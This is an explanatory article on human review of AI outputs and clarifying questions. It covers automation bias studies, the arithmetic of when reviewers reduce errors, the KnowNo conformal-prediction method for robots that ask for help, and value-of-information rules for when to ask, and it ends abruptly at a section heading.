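# Clarifying questions and human review in AI decisions: how they work and whether they improve the outcome

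## What human review and clarifying questions are, and how to tell whether they work

An AI system that makes or prepares decisions can involve a person in two ways. It can ask a clarifying question when it lacks a fact or preference that the decision depends on, or it can finish the work and submit it for human review, in which a person accepts, changes or rejects the result. If the decision cannot take effect until the person has answered or approved, this is called human in the loop. Radiologists may work this way with software that marks suspicious regions on a scan, and so do programmers who approve the commands a coding agent proposes to run.

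Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people oversee AI systems in high-risk uses such as hiring, law enforcement and health care. But it is easier to include a person in the process than to ensure that they influence the decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system, and judges its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. By that standard, a reviewer's signature alone does not make oversight effective. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* points to strong evidence that people accept AI more readily when a human takes part, but much weaker evidence that the human reduces the risk. Review that increases acceptance without reducing risk leads people to trust a system more than they should.

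### Answering and checking

Suppose an AI system pays a company's invoices. A furniture supplier bills the company €4,800, and two departments have open orders for exactly that amount. The records don't show which department should pay, so the system asks the office manager. The manager is an answerer, a person who supplies something the AI lacks. If the system already knows the department, it fills in the payee, account number and amount, then sends the payment to an accountant for approval. The accountant is a checker, a person who judges something the AI has already produced.

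Answering an AI's question and reviewing its decisions require different things, even if the same person does both. The office manager only needs to know who ordered the desks, and doesn't have to be better than the AI at processing invoices. The accountant has to tell the AI's good payments from its bad ones, even though the company presumably bought the system because it processes invoices well.

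Questions can fail too. The system may not detect that information is missing and so not ask, or the manager may guess the answer. A question is worth asking if the answer could change the payment and the expected improvement outweighs the interruption. The manager's roles of answering questions and reviewing decisions can also overlap. If the system writes that it assumes the desks belong to Marketing and asks for confirmation, the manager is reviewing a proposal and can approve it without checking, as with any other proposal.

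According to Gaube and colleagues, a human check works only if the relevant cues are available and the checker notices them, interprets them correctly, and has the authority and a practical way to step in. An approval screen that shows the supplier's name and the amount, but not that the bank account changed last week, fails the first condition, however careful the accountant is.

### Automation bias

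A checker may not use the evidence even when all of it is on the screen. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to treat the lack of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong, despite other available evidence. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice. For example, the system marks a new bank account as verified, and the accountant approves the payment although the supplier's letter on file gives a different number. An error of omission is missing a problem that the system did not flag. For example, no alert appears on an invoice that the company already paid in March, so nobody checks it.

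The worry long predates present-day AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about operators in process plants, with examples from the flight deck. She observed that designers automate because they regard operators as unreliable, then leave them whatever could not be automated, including monitoring the automation. People do this job badly. Citing earlier studies of vigilance, she wrote that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

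Bainbridge's more serious objection concerns competence. The company installed the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, but the operator must judge whether it is doing the job properly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since it is unclear how people whose judgement was not adequate for the decision could have a basis for rejecting the computer's. The operator's skill also decays through disuse, so the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training that person. She argued much of this from fairly few studies, and direct experimental evidence on reviewers came later.

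*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots with the automated checklist, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) then compared people with and without an aid on identical events in *Does automation bias decision-making?*. Skitka details the design in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever they passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge went into the red, for a total of 100 events.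 Half the students had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could miss events or give faulty directions, but that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid gave no prompt for six events, and for six others it gave a directive that the instruments contradicted.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives (about 65%). Only one of them followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

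The students did better overall with the aid, with 88.67 correct responses over all 100 events against 83.68 in the unaided group. On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, they gave about 83 correct responses against 72. The aid prevented about eleven ordinary slips, but on the 12 events where it failed, it led to about six errors that the students would hardly have made without it. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, unaided participants outperformed the others, but in the NASA report's figures this is true only of those 12 events.

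These were students on a simplified task, but professionals did no better in a related trial. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), pilots on simulated flights received a false engine-fire message. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of fire. Almost all of them shut down the engine anyway, yet said on a questionnaire afterwards that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

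In a further experiment with 144 students, Skitka varied whether people worked alone or in pairs, whether the word "Verify" appeared with each directive, and what the training covered. Adding a second crew member made no difference, nor did the on-screen reminder or telling participants that they must verify. Explicitly teaching people about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors.

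Researchers still dispute why people behave this way. Jovchevski and colleagues contrast two explanations. One is mental economy, in which the prompt spares people the effort of looking, and the other is overtrust, in which people think the machine is more competent than it is. They also separate a weak form of the bias, where the person never consults the contrary evidence, from a strong form, where the person sees it and follows the system anyway. The students in Skitka's study don't fit the overtrust explanation well, because they estimated the aid's reliability at about 82% when it was actually 94%, yet still made errors by following it.

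Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experimental literature and proposed that attention links these phenomena. In complacency, people with several competing tasks withdraw attention from the one that the automation appears to be handling. In automation bias, people similarly stop looking for evidence too early because of a prompt or the lack of one. Complacency occurred in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. The attention account explains the joystick experiment well enough, but competing tasks may not be necessary. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, also found automation bias among people with a single task, such as interpreting a computerised ECG.

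The bias has carried over to newer systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats it as a risk to human autonomy and notes accumulating evidence of it in work with generative AI. In one randomised experiment, 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, or when they held more favourable attitudes toward AI. If an approval screen requires one click to approve but five fields to correct, some errors will get through because of the extra effort. The same report cites a clinical study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after some months of working with it, much as Bainbridge feared. It also cautions that the size and persistence of automation bias vary by task, interface and accountability, so no single figure for human over-reliance applies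 to every workplace.

### When review lowers the error rate

People can also trust an algorithm too little. After seeing it make mistakes, some discount its advice even where it outperforms them, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. A reviewer can therefore spoil a good output as well as miss a bad one, and a fair test of review has to count both kinds of error.

Let *e* be the AI's error rate, the share of its outputs that are wrong. The catch rate *c* is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. The false override rate *f* is the share of the AI's correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Assume for now that the reviewer puts every caught error right. The errors left after review are then the AI's mistakes that slipped through, *e*(1 − *c*), plus the good outputs that the reviewer spoiled, (1 − *e*)*f*:

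final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Without review the error rate is simply *e*. Subtracting one from the other shows that review helps only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, which is to say, only if the reviewer repairs more than the reviewer breaks. (The comparison is with the AI working alone. Whether the pair also beats the person working alone is a separate matter.)

Suppose the accountant catches 30% of wrong payments and wrongly changes 2% of correct ones, so *c* = 0.30 and *f* = 0.02. The table shows the results for 1,000 invoices under systems of different quality, with the same accountant reviewing each system's payments.

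| AI error rate *e* | Wrong before review | Caught | Spoiled | Wrong after review | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 200 | 60 | 16 | 156 | 0.156 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 30 | 18 | 88 | 0.088 |
| 0.02 | 20 | 6 | about 20 | about 34 | 0.034 |

When the AI's error rate is 10%, the review helps a little. At 2%, it leaves the company with considerably more wrong payments than it would have had without the review. The accountant is equally accurate in both cases, but at 2% there are fewer errors to catch and more correct payments to spoil. For this reviewer, the break-even AI error rate is *f*/(*c* + *f*), or 6.25%.

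The condition can also be written as *c*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*, which shows why a better AI needs a more discriminating reviewer. The right-hand side is the number of correct outputs for every wrong one, which is 9 when the AI errs 10% of the time and 49 when it errs 2% of the time. The accountant is 15 times as likely to change a wrong payment as a correct one, a ratio that is high enough at the 10% error rate but far too low at 2%. To be useful at 2%, the accountant would have to either bring false overrides below about 0.6% with the same catch rate or catch more than 98% of the errors with the same false override rate.

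More suspicion alone does not solve this problem. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which an observer must separate a signal from background noise. An observer who lowers the threshold for objecting will catch more errors but also raise more false objections. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) applies this to tests of how well people check AI work. It notes that a score that counts only the errors caught rewards suspicion, and that the best threshold depends on how rare errors are. In the simplest textbook version of the theory, with normally distributed evidence of equal spread, our accountant's best policy at a 2% error rate would be to object to almost nothing. The catch rate would drop to about 4%, and the final error rate would improve from 2% to roughly 1.97%. A larger improvement requires better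 evidence or greater skill, so that *c* rises without raising *f*.

In-Mind illustrates the problem with an imaginary diagnostic system that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%. If the doctors make their own diagnosis each time and impose it whenever they disagree, and their mistakes are independent of the system's, they will catch about 80% of its errors but also overturn 20% of its correct diagnoses. The final error rate will be 20%, double the system's own rate, so the doctors can improve the outcome only if they know when not to overrule the system.

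Skitka's flight experiment provides real numbers for the same calculation. The aid was wrong on 12 events in 100, so *e* = 0.12. On average, the students got about 5.6 of those 12 right, a catch rate of 0.47, and went wrong on nearly 6% of the events where the aid was correct (*f*). Their overall error rate was therefore 11.3%, against 12% for someone who always followed the aid, an improvement of less than one percentage point even though they had infallible instruments in front of them. The figure for *f* makes review look somewhat worse than it was, because it includes presses that came too late as well as deliberate disagreement.

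The catch rate, held fixed so far, may well fall in practice as the AI improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research showing that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often, and an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate. A higher volume of cases can also outweigh better review. If AI-assisted development triples the applications that reach a review agency, while better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half.

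The formula assumes that every caught error gets corrected, which is often untrue. The accountant may spot the wrong account number and replace it with another wrong one. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payment errors in the US food-assistance programme, varied how often a person successfully corrects a real error that the AI has flagged. The number of jurisdictions that reached the target by reviewing only flagged cases fell from 21 when every correction succeeded to 17 when 60% did. In the invoice example, correcting only 60% of caught errors would lower the accountant's effective catch rate to 0.18 and eliminate the modest gain at a 10% error rate.

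However, the formula counts all errors alike. Money paid to a fraudster may never be recovered, while a wrongly blocked payment may require only a phone call to apologize. If the first error costs ten times as much as the second, catching 6 bad payments is worth blocking 20 good ones, even though the error rate goes up. Anyone who defends review on these grounds should state what each kind of error costs and include the cost of the reviewer's time.

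### Why the override rate proves so little

Organisations rarely know *c* or *f*. They usually have the override rate, the share of all AI outputs that the reviewer changes, because any approval system can log it. In the notation above, it equals *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*. The benefit of review is the difference between those two terms, so it can't be calculated from the override rate, which is their sum.

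Two companies whose accountants each change 1% of an AI's payment decisions can end up with very different error rates. In one, the AI errs 1% of the time and the accountant corrects every error without introducing any, so no payments are wrong. In the other, the AI errs 20% of the time and the accountant, who barely looks, catches one error in twenty, so 19% of payments are wrong. A low override rate can therefore mean a good AI or an inattentive reviewer, and so can the high approval rates among users of coding agents. A high override rate is just as ambiguous, since the reviewer may be correcting a poor system's errors or changing decisions that a good system got right.

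Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they caught the errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people checked the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. With the existing display of the agent's steps, they missed small but consequential errors. A redesigned interface spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Similarly, in a controlled study described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault. The same paper cites a study by Pan and colleagues, which found that 74% of 86 deployed agent systems rely primarily on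 human evaluation.

To measure the catch rate, someone has to know independently which outputs were wrong. A company can have a second accountant re-examine a random sample of approved payments, and re-examine the overridden ones to find the false overrides. It can also plant errors and count how many the reviewer catches. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions similar proposals, called reliance drills. Bainbridge cautioned that operators will stop trusting a system if its failure rate is artificially raised to keep them alert. Planting many errors presumably carries the same risk, and the loss of trust would raise *f*.

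## A robot that asks multiple-choice questions

A system that asks questions before it acts needs a rule for when it is uncertain enough to interrupt someone. KnowNo, short for "Know When You Don't Know", is an early and much-copied rule for robots that plan with a large language model. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced it, in work done at Princeton University and Google DeepMind. In one example, a person tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave", but the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. The metal bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire.

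KnowNo works from a text description of the scene, such as a list of the objects on the counter. The language model receives this description, the instruction and a few worked examples from other scenes, and writes four different next steps. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles and letters the five options, and asks the model for the letter of the correct one. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so the software uses the probability of each letter as the model's confidence in that option.

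The letters matter because a long sentence tends to get a lower probability than a short one, regardless of how good the option is. In a simulated test where the options varied a lot in length, the robot asked for help every time when it scored whole sentences and 79% of the time when it scored letters.

The software keeps every option whose confidence reaches a threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the robot asks a person to choose, and the person picks the right one or stops the robot if the right one isn't listed. Someone who picks "an option not listed here" supplies the missing action. The robot can also phrase the question more naturally. For a robot that sorts toy food by preference, a choice between putting the peanut butter on the blue plate or the green plate becomes "Do you like peanut butter or not?"

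With a threshold of 5%, several options would pass in most scenes and the robot would ask constantly, while at 40% it would often act on the only option that passed and be wrong. Language models are often overconfident, so people can't pick a safe threshold by intuition, and KnowNo instead calculates it from past cases.

### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's confidence into a prediction set, a list of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. It requires a calibration set, made up of cases that have known right answers and resemble those the system will handle later.

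Each calibration case gets a score equal to 1 minus the model's confidence in the right action, so a high score means the model did badly. A confidence of 0.92 gives a score of 0.08, and a confidence of 0.12 gives a score of 0.88.

Suppose the kitchen robot has 19 calibration cases and its owner accepts an error rate of 10%. These are the scores, invented for illustration and sorted from smallest to largest:

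0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.21, 0.25, 0.30, 0.34, 0.41, 0.48, 0.55, 0.62, **0.70**, 0.88

With *N* cases and an error target *ε*, the method uses the score in position (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up, as the threshold. Here that is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest score is 0.70. An option enters the prediction set if 1 minus its confidence is at most 0.70, which means its confidence is at least 0.30. The table applies this threshold to two instructions, again with invented confidences.

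| Option | "Place the bowl in the microwave" | "Place the plastic bowl in the microwave" |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Put the plastic bowl next to the microwave | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Put the metal bowl next to the microwave | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| An option not listed here | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| **Prediction set** | plastic bowl, metal bowl | plastic bowl |
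| **What the robot does** | asks which bowl | acts |

The 10% error rate follows from a simple argument about ranks. If the new case comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 20. The prediction set misses the right answer only if the new score is higher than the 18th smallest calibration score, which puts the new case 19th or 20th. The chance of that is 2 in 20, or 10%. In general:

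probability that the set contains the right answer ≥ 1 − *ε*

The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. A worse model gives the right answers less confidence, which raises the calibration scores and lowers the threshold. More options then pass, so the robot asks more often. With a better model, the robot asks less often under the same guarantee.

If the person always picks the right option when it is in the set, the guarantee also applies to completing tasks. The robot then fails only when the right option is missing, so it succeeds in at least 1 − *ε* of cases.

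This guarantee holds only on average. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) notes that KnowNo bounds the risk of failure without verifying individual actions. In one kitchen trial, the instruction was "Put the soda in the drawer", with a Coke and a Sprite on the counter and two drawers below. The prediction set contained only one option, putting the Coke in the top drawer, so the robot asked nothing. The person happened to mean that, and the trial counted as a success. Ren and colleagues attribute the result to the model's bias toward top drawers.

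The average is also over possible calibration sets, so the threshold from any one set can miss the target. With only 19 cases, about one calibration set in a hundred would give a threshold that covers the right answer less than 70% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 cases and a stricter version of the method, which gives a 99% probability that their own calibration set's threshold meets the target.

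### Tasks with several steps

Sorting a table of food takes several decisions, and each one changes the scene for the next. The ranking argument does not apply to these steps because they are not independent draws from one source. Errors would also add up over a task. If three independent steps each succeed 90% of the time, all three succeed only 73% of the time.

KnowNo treats the whole task as one case. During calibration, the software records the model's confidence in the correct action at every step and keeps only the lowest. A task with confidences of 0.90, 0.40 and 0.80 gets a score of 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. The threshold is calculated from these task scores in the usual way, and the robot applies it at each step. If the lowest confidence in the sequence meets the threshold, all the others do too, so the right action is in the set at every step in at least 1 − *ε* of tasks. Because each task's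 score reflects its lowest confidence, the threshold is lower and the robot asks more questions.

Some instructions have more than one acceptable answer. If someone asks for a soda, either the Coke or the Sprite may do, and the set only has to contain one of them. But for tasks with several steps, the proof holds only if the person chooses the acceptable option that the model ranked highest. Ren and colleagues therefore list the options in order of the model's confidence. That order can also lead to automation bias, since the easiest reply is to take the first option without reading the rest.

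### What the experiments found

Ren and colleagues first tested KnowNo on a simulated robot arm that moved coloured blocks and bowls, with a success target of 85% and 200 trials per method in each setting. The instructions were vague in one of three ways: they used an unusual name for an object or colour (such as "receptacle" for a bowl), left the number open ("a few blocks"), or left the position open ("next to the green bowl"). KnowNo asked for help in 18% of tasks with unusual names, 69% with vague positions and 79% with vague numbers. Overall, its success rate stayed closer to the target than any other method's.

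The main comparison method was Simple Set, which adds options in order of confidence until their combined confidence exceeds the target. It uses the same confidences as KnowNo but without calibration. In tests on two physical robots, Ren and colleagues tuned Simple Set to produce correct plans as often as KnowNo, so the methods differed mainly in how much the robots asked.

| Robot and target | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Questions |
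|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting robot, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | No help | 41% | 38% | none |
| Kitchen robot, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | No help | 62% | 51% | none |

The sorting robot placed three toy foods at a time on a "like" plate or a "dislike" plate for a simulated person who preferred healthy food. The instruction revealed only some of that person's preferences, so the robot often could not have known which plate was right. Asking questions nearly doubled its success rate, but it asked at least one in 92% of its 50 trials.

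The kitchen robot asked 67 questions per 100 tasks, and the help it received raised the share of correct plans from 62% to 87%. About 25 of those questions therefore prevented a wrong plan. The other 42 or so did not change the outcome, mostly because the model's top choice was already right. Some of them were still reasonable, since the robot should not act on a guess about which drawer someone means, even if the guess happens to be right.

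Ren and colleagues also repeated the kitchen planning with GPT-3.5, without running the robot. This model was biased towards the letters D and E and against A and B, whatever the options were. It still reached 87% correct plans but asked a question in 86% of tasks, as the theory predicts for a poor model.

### Conditions for the guarantee

The calibration cases have to resemble the tasks the robot will later face. Ren and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by drawing both from the same distribution of scenes and instructions. They suggest that a home robot could collect its own cases by asking its user's true intentions during a trial period. Labelling 400 cases for the experiments took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step ones. That isn't much work, but the guarantee no longer holds if the household later buys different kitchenware or a guest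 phrases requests differently. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) also notes that the underlying assumption is less plausible when a system makes decisions in sequence.

An average guarantee doesn't ensure that the robot asks about the right instructions. For *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks, each pair with an ambiguous and a clear version. When they ran KnowNo with GPT-3.5 on Ren and colleagues' tasks, they roughly reproduced the original results, with 79% success and questions in 80% of cases. On the new tasks, which had longer instructions and more objects, KnowNo and two related methods did poorly. They tended to ask either always or never, whether or not the instruction was ambiguous. A much simpler method, in which the model labels its own choice "certain" or "uncertain", captured the user's intention more often in most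 comparisons. The tests used models from 2023 and 2024 and a different measure of success, so the results don't contradict the mathematical guarantee, but they suggest that the original tasks were unusually easy.

The text description also has to be correct. The sorting robot's object detector had trouble telling toy peanut butter from a toy meat patty, so Ren and colleagues stopped putting such items in the same scene. The robot must then be able to carry out the action it chooses. The kitchen robot succeeded only about 86% of the time, so although 87% of its plans were correct, it completed only 76% of its tasks, well below the 85% target.

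*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses this last problem. Its robot arm generates ten possible movements, predicts the result of each, and describes it in words. A vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, scores these descriptions and a "none of the above" option against the instruction. If the prediction set contains one movement, the robot performs it. If it contains several options, the robot asks what the person meant. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks the person to guide the arm physically and learns from the correction.

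One test instruction was to put a block in the hole on the user's "dominant-hand side". If all ten movements aimed for the right-hand hole, the model tended to approve one of them without allowing for a left-handed user. Yuan and colleagues reduced this overconfidence by having the model list the user's possible intentions before it scored the movements. With an 85% target, clarifying questions raised success on ambiguous instructions by a further 15% over a version without calibration. The guarantee now covers the robot's physical ability, but it depends on accurate predictions and descriptions of the movements.

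### When the person answers wrongly

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly. Ren and colleagues name human error as a subject for future work and do not calculate its effect, but a simple bound follows from their setup. Let *h* be the share of tasks in which the robot asks, and *w* the share of questions that get a wrong answer. A plan fails only if the right option is missing from the set, or if the robot asks and the person answers wrongly. The chance that at least one of these happens is no greater than the sum of their chances, so:

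guaranteed success = 1 − *ε* − *hw*

For the kitchen robot, *ε* = 0.15 and *h* = 0.67. If people answer 10% of its questions wrongly, the guaranteed success rate falls from 85% to about 78% (0.85 − 0.1 × 0.67 = 0.783), not counting failures of the arm.

The loss is larger for tasks with several steps. If the sorting robot takes one step for each of its three foods and asks at 58% of steps, it asks about 1.7 questions per task. If 10% of the answers are wrong, its guarantee falls from 75% to about 58%.

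A stricter error target only partly makes up for this, because it leads to more questions and so to more wrong answers. A robot that asks every time can do no better than the person, who in this example is right 90% of the time. When the model alone would be right 97% of the time, asking that person makes an error more likely. KnowNo's rule doesn't account for this or for the burden of interrupting the person.

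The 10% is an assumption, and real people may do much worse. Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, tested written requests for help in an online game with 240 participants. Some wrote requests on the robot's behalf, and others had to act on them, for example by connecting two robot parts or fetching an object. Success depended heavily on what the person acting on the request knew. People who could see reference information, such as the names of the parts, succeeded 76.2% of the time, compared with 47.9% for those who could not. In the repair task, people without the part names did better when the request also described a part's colour or shape. These failure rates can't directly replace the 10%, because carrying out a request is harder than choosing from a list and the participants could not ask for clarification.

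Asking easier questions should lower *w*. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, criticise KnowNo for assuming correct answers. Their system asks about the visible feature that best separates the possible objects, as in "Which book would you like, the red, orange, or white one?" If two features separate the objects equally well, it chooses the one that people find easier to remember, based on a survey of 1,200 people. In an online evaluation with scenes from a university campus, the system identified the intended object 88.5% of the time. Terashima and colleagues do not account for the remaining wrong answers in a guarantee like KnowNo's.

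In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) tested vision-language models on a simulated robot that had failed at a task, for example by dropping an object. The model had to identify the cause or ask for help. To include human error, they scripted a stand-in for the human that gave the right cause 80% of the time, an unhelpful reply 15% of the time and a wrong cause 5% of the time. On their own, the four models with results for this test did no better than always guessing the most common cause. When they asked, they were right 70% to 81% of the time, about as often as the stand-in.

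Those figures depended on replies that used the same words as the robot's list of causes. Pathak and Krishna then rephrased the replies as an ordinary person might, for example "it kept sliding right out of the fingers". Two of the four models held up, but the other two fell from 79% to 54% and from 77% to 48%. So a correct answer can still lead to the wrong action. Unlike a free conversation, KnowNo's format avoids this risk because the person picks a lettered option.

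### Asking fewer questions

Since the loss in the bound is *h* times *w*, a robot that asks less often also loses less to wrong answers. Much of the work that followed KnowNo tries to reduce *h* while still meeting the success target. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) describes several variants, including IntroPlan, in which the model consults similar examples from people before it judges the options. *LBAP* (2024) combines the model's confidence with an estimate of whether each action is feasible, to rule out impossible options. In a simulation with a success rate of 60%, this cut the help rate from 30.1% to 8.9%.

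These methods leave the language model unchanged. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) trains the model to produce smaller prediction sets. Ordinary training rewards the model for assigning more confidence to the correct action. CoFineLLM adds a penalty when the prediction set contains both the correct action and the most likely alternative. If the correct action is missing, the penalty is essentially switched off, so the model first learns to include the correct action and then to exclude alternatives. The threshold for including an action depends on the model, so the training process recalculates it at regular intervals.

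Wang and colleagues tested a small model, Gemma3-1B, on missions in a grid world, such as putting a yellow ball next to a red key. Before training, it needed help at every step. With a 95% target, ordinary training reduced the help rate to 12.7% of steps, and the added penalty reduced it further, to 9.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the model getting better at the task. The penalty had a larger effect with an 85% target, where the help rate fell from 3.7% to 1.0%, and very little effect with a 96% target, where it fell from 14.4% to 13.3%.

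The trained model also did well on 80 missions with unfamiliar objects and layouts, although the guarantee did not formally apply because the calibration cases no longer matched the test missions. It asked questions at 6% of steps, compared with 11.7% after ordinary training, and 98.1% of its plans were correct. The 98.1% figure, like KnowNo's, is calculated as if every question were answered correctly.

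## Deciding which question is worth a person's time

KnowNo's threshold limits how often a robot gets a task wrong, but it doesn't account for how bad each mistake would be or how much of the person's time a question takes. A system can account for both by using value of information, an idea that decision theorists developed in the 1960s. It measures how much learning a fact before deciding is expected to improve the decision, which the system can compare with the burden of asking.

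Suppose that a wrong invoice payment costs the company 10 and a question to the office manager costs 1. If the payment system is 60% confident that the desks belong to Marketing, paying without asking has an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4. A correct answer removes that loss, so the system should ask, which saves the company 3 on average after the cost of the question. At 95% confidence, the answer would save only 0.5, less than the question costs, so the system should pay without asking. The break-even point is 90% confidence, where the expected loss equals the cost of the question.

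A system should ask a question when (1 − *p*)*L* > *c*, where *p* is its confidence, *L* is the loss from a mistake and *c* is the cost of asking. The right confidence threshold therefore depends on the size of the loss. If asking costs 1 and a wrong payment would cost 100, the system should ask at any confidence below 99%. If a wrong payment would cost 2, it should pay without asking at any confidence above 50%.

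Suppose instead that the manager names the right department only 90% of the time. If the system is 60% confident, asking saves 3 instead of 4, which still justifies the question. If it is 95% confident, asking saves nothing, because the system should charge Marketing whatever the manager says. Even if the manager named the other department, that department would have only about a 32% chance of being the right one.

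### An early assistant that could act, ask or do nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this reasoning to LookOut, a Microsoft Research prototype that scheduled meetings from email. When the user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then filled in an appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or did nothing.

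Each option has one value if the user wants the service and another if they don't. This table uses invented values on Horvitz's scale from 0 to 1.

| LookOut's choice | User wants to schedule | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in an appointment | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The expected value of each choice is the average of its two entries, weighted by their probabilities. With these numbers, doing nothing is best when the probability that the user wants to schedule is below 30%, asking is best between 30% and 87.5%, and acting is best above that. Both thresholds depend on the values, which vary with the situation. An unwanted appointment window does more harm to someone concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold for acting. If the user is in a hurry, a missed chance to help does more harm, which lowers that threshold.

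The timing of a question also affects how disruptive it is. Horvitz found that people spent more time reading longer messages, up to a limit, before they opened the calendar themselves. LookOut therefore waited before offering help, and withdrew if the user didn't answer its question. The paper describes the design and this study of timing, but doesn't report a trial of whether the thresholds made scheduling easier.

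### Letting a language model estimate the value

LookOut had one service to offer and one question to ask about it, but an agent built on a large language model may have to choose among dozens of possible intentions and questions. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model to estimate the probabilities needed for this choice. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. For each candidate question, it predicts the possible answers and revises its probabilities as if it had received each one. The software then calculates the value of the best action after each answer, averages the results, and subtracts the value of acting now. It also subtracts a penalty for asking the question. The agent asks the question with the highest remaining value, and acts once no question has a value above zero.

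Dong and colleagues tested this on a guessing game with two levels of stakes. Identifying an animal from a list of 100 earned 1 point, and diagnosing a patient from a list of 15 diseases earned 10. They compared the method with agents that asked a fixed number of questions and with agents that kept asking until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold.

Two games, each with a penalty of 0.05 points per question, illustrate the difference. In the animal game, the value-of-information agent stopped after 8 questions and correctly guessed an alpaca, though it was only 55% confident. An agent with a 90% confidence threshold needed 17 questions to reach the same answer. In the medical game, the threshold agent stopped after 9 questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome. The value-of-information agent kept going because, with 10 points at stake, another question was still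 worth the penalty. It continued to a 13th question and changed its diagnosis to constipation.

The method matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions across four tasks, which also included flight booking and online shopping. The alternatives had to be tuned separately for each task and each penalty for asking a question, which would be hard to do in advance in a real system. When the penalty was close to zero, however, asking the maximum number of questions did slightly better in the guessing game with GPT-4.1.

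The method also failed when the penalty for asking was high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.20 per question, it scored −0.96 in the guessing game, while an agent that never asked scored zero. If the model's probabilities had been accurate, each question would have been worth its penalty on average, and the agent could have expected to score at least as well as one that never asked. The likely cause is therefore poor calibration, meaning that the model's stated confidence did not match how often it was right. Dong and colleagues found calibration reasonable for animals but worse for diseases.

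### Questions about a tool's parameters

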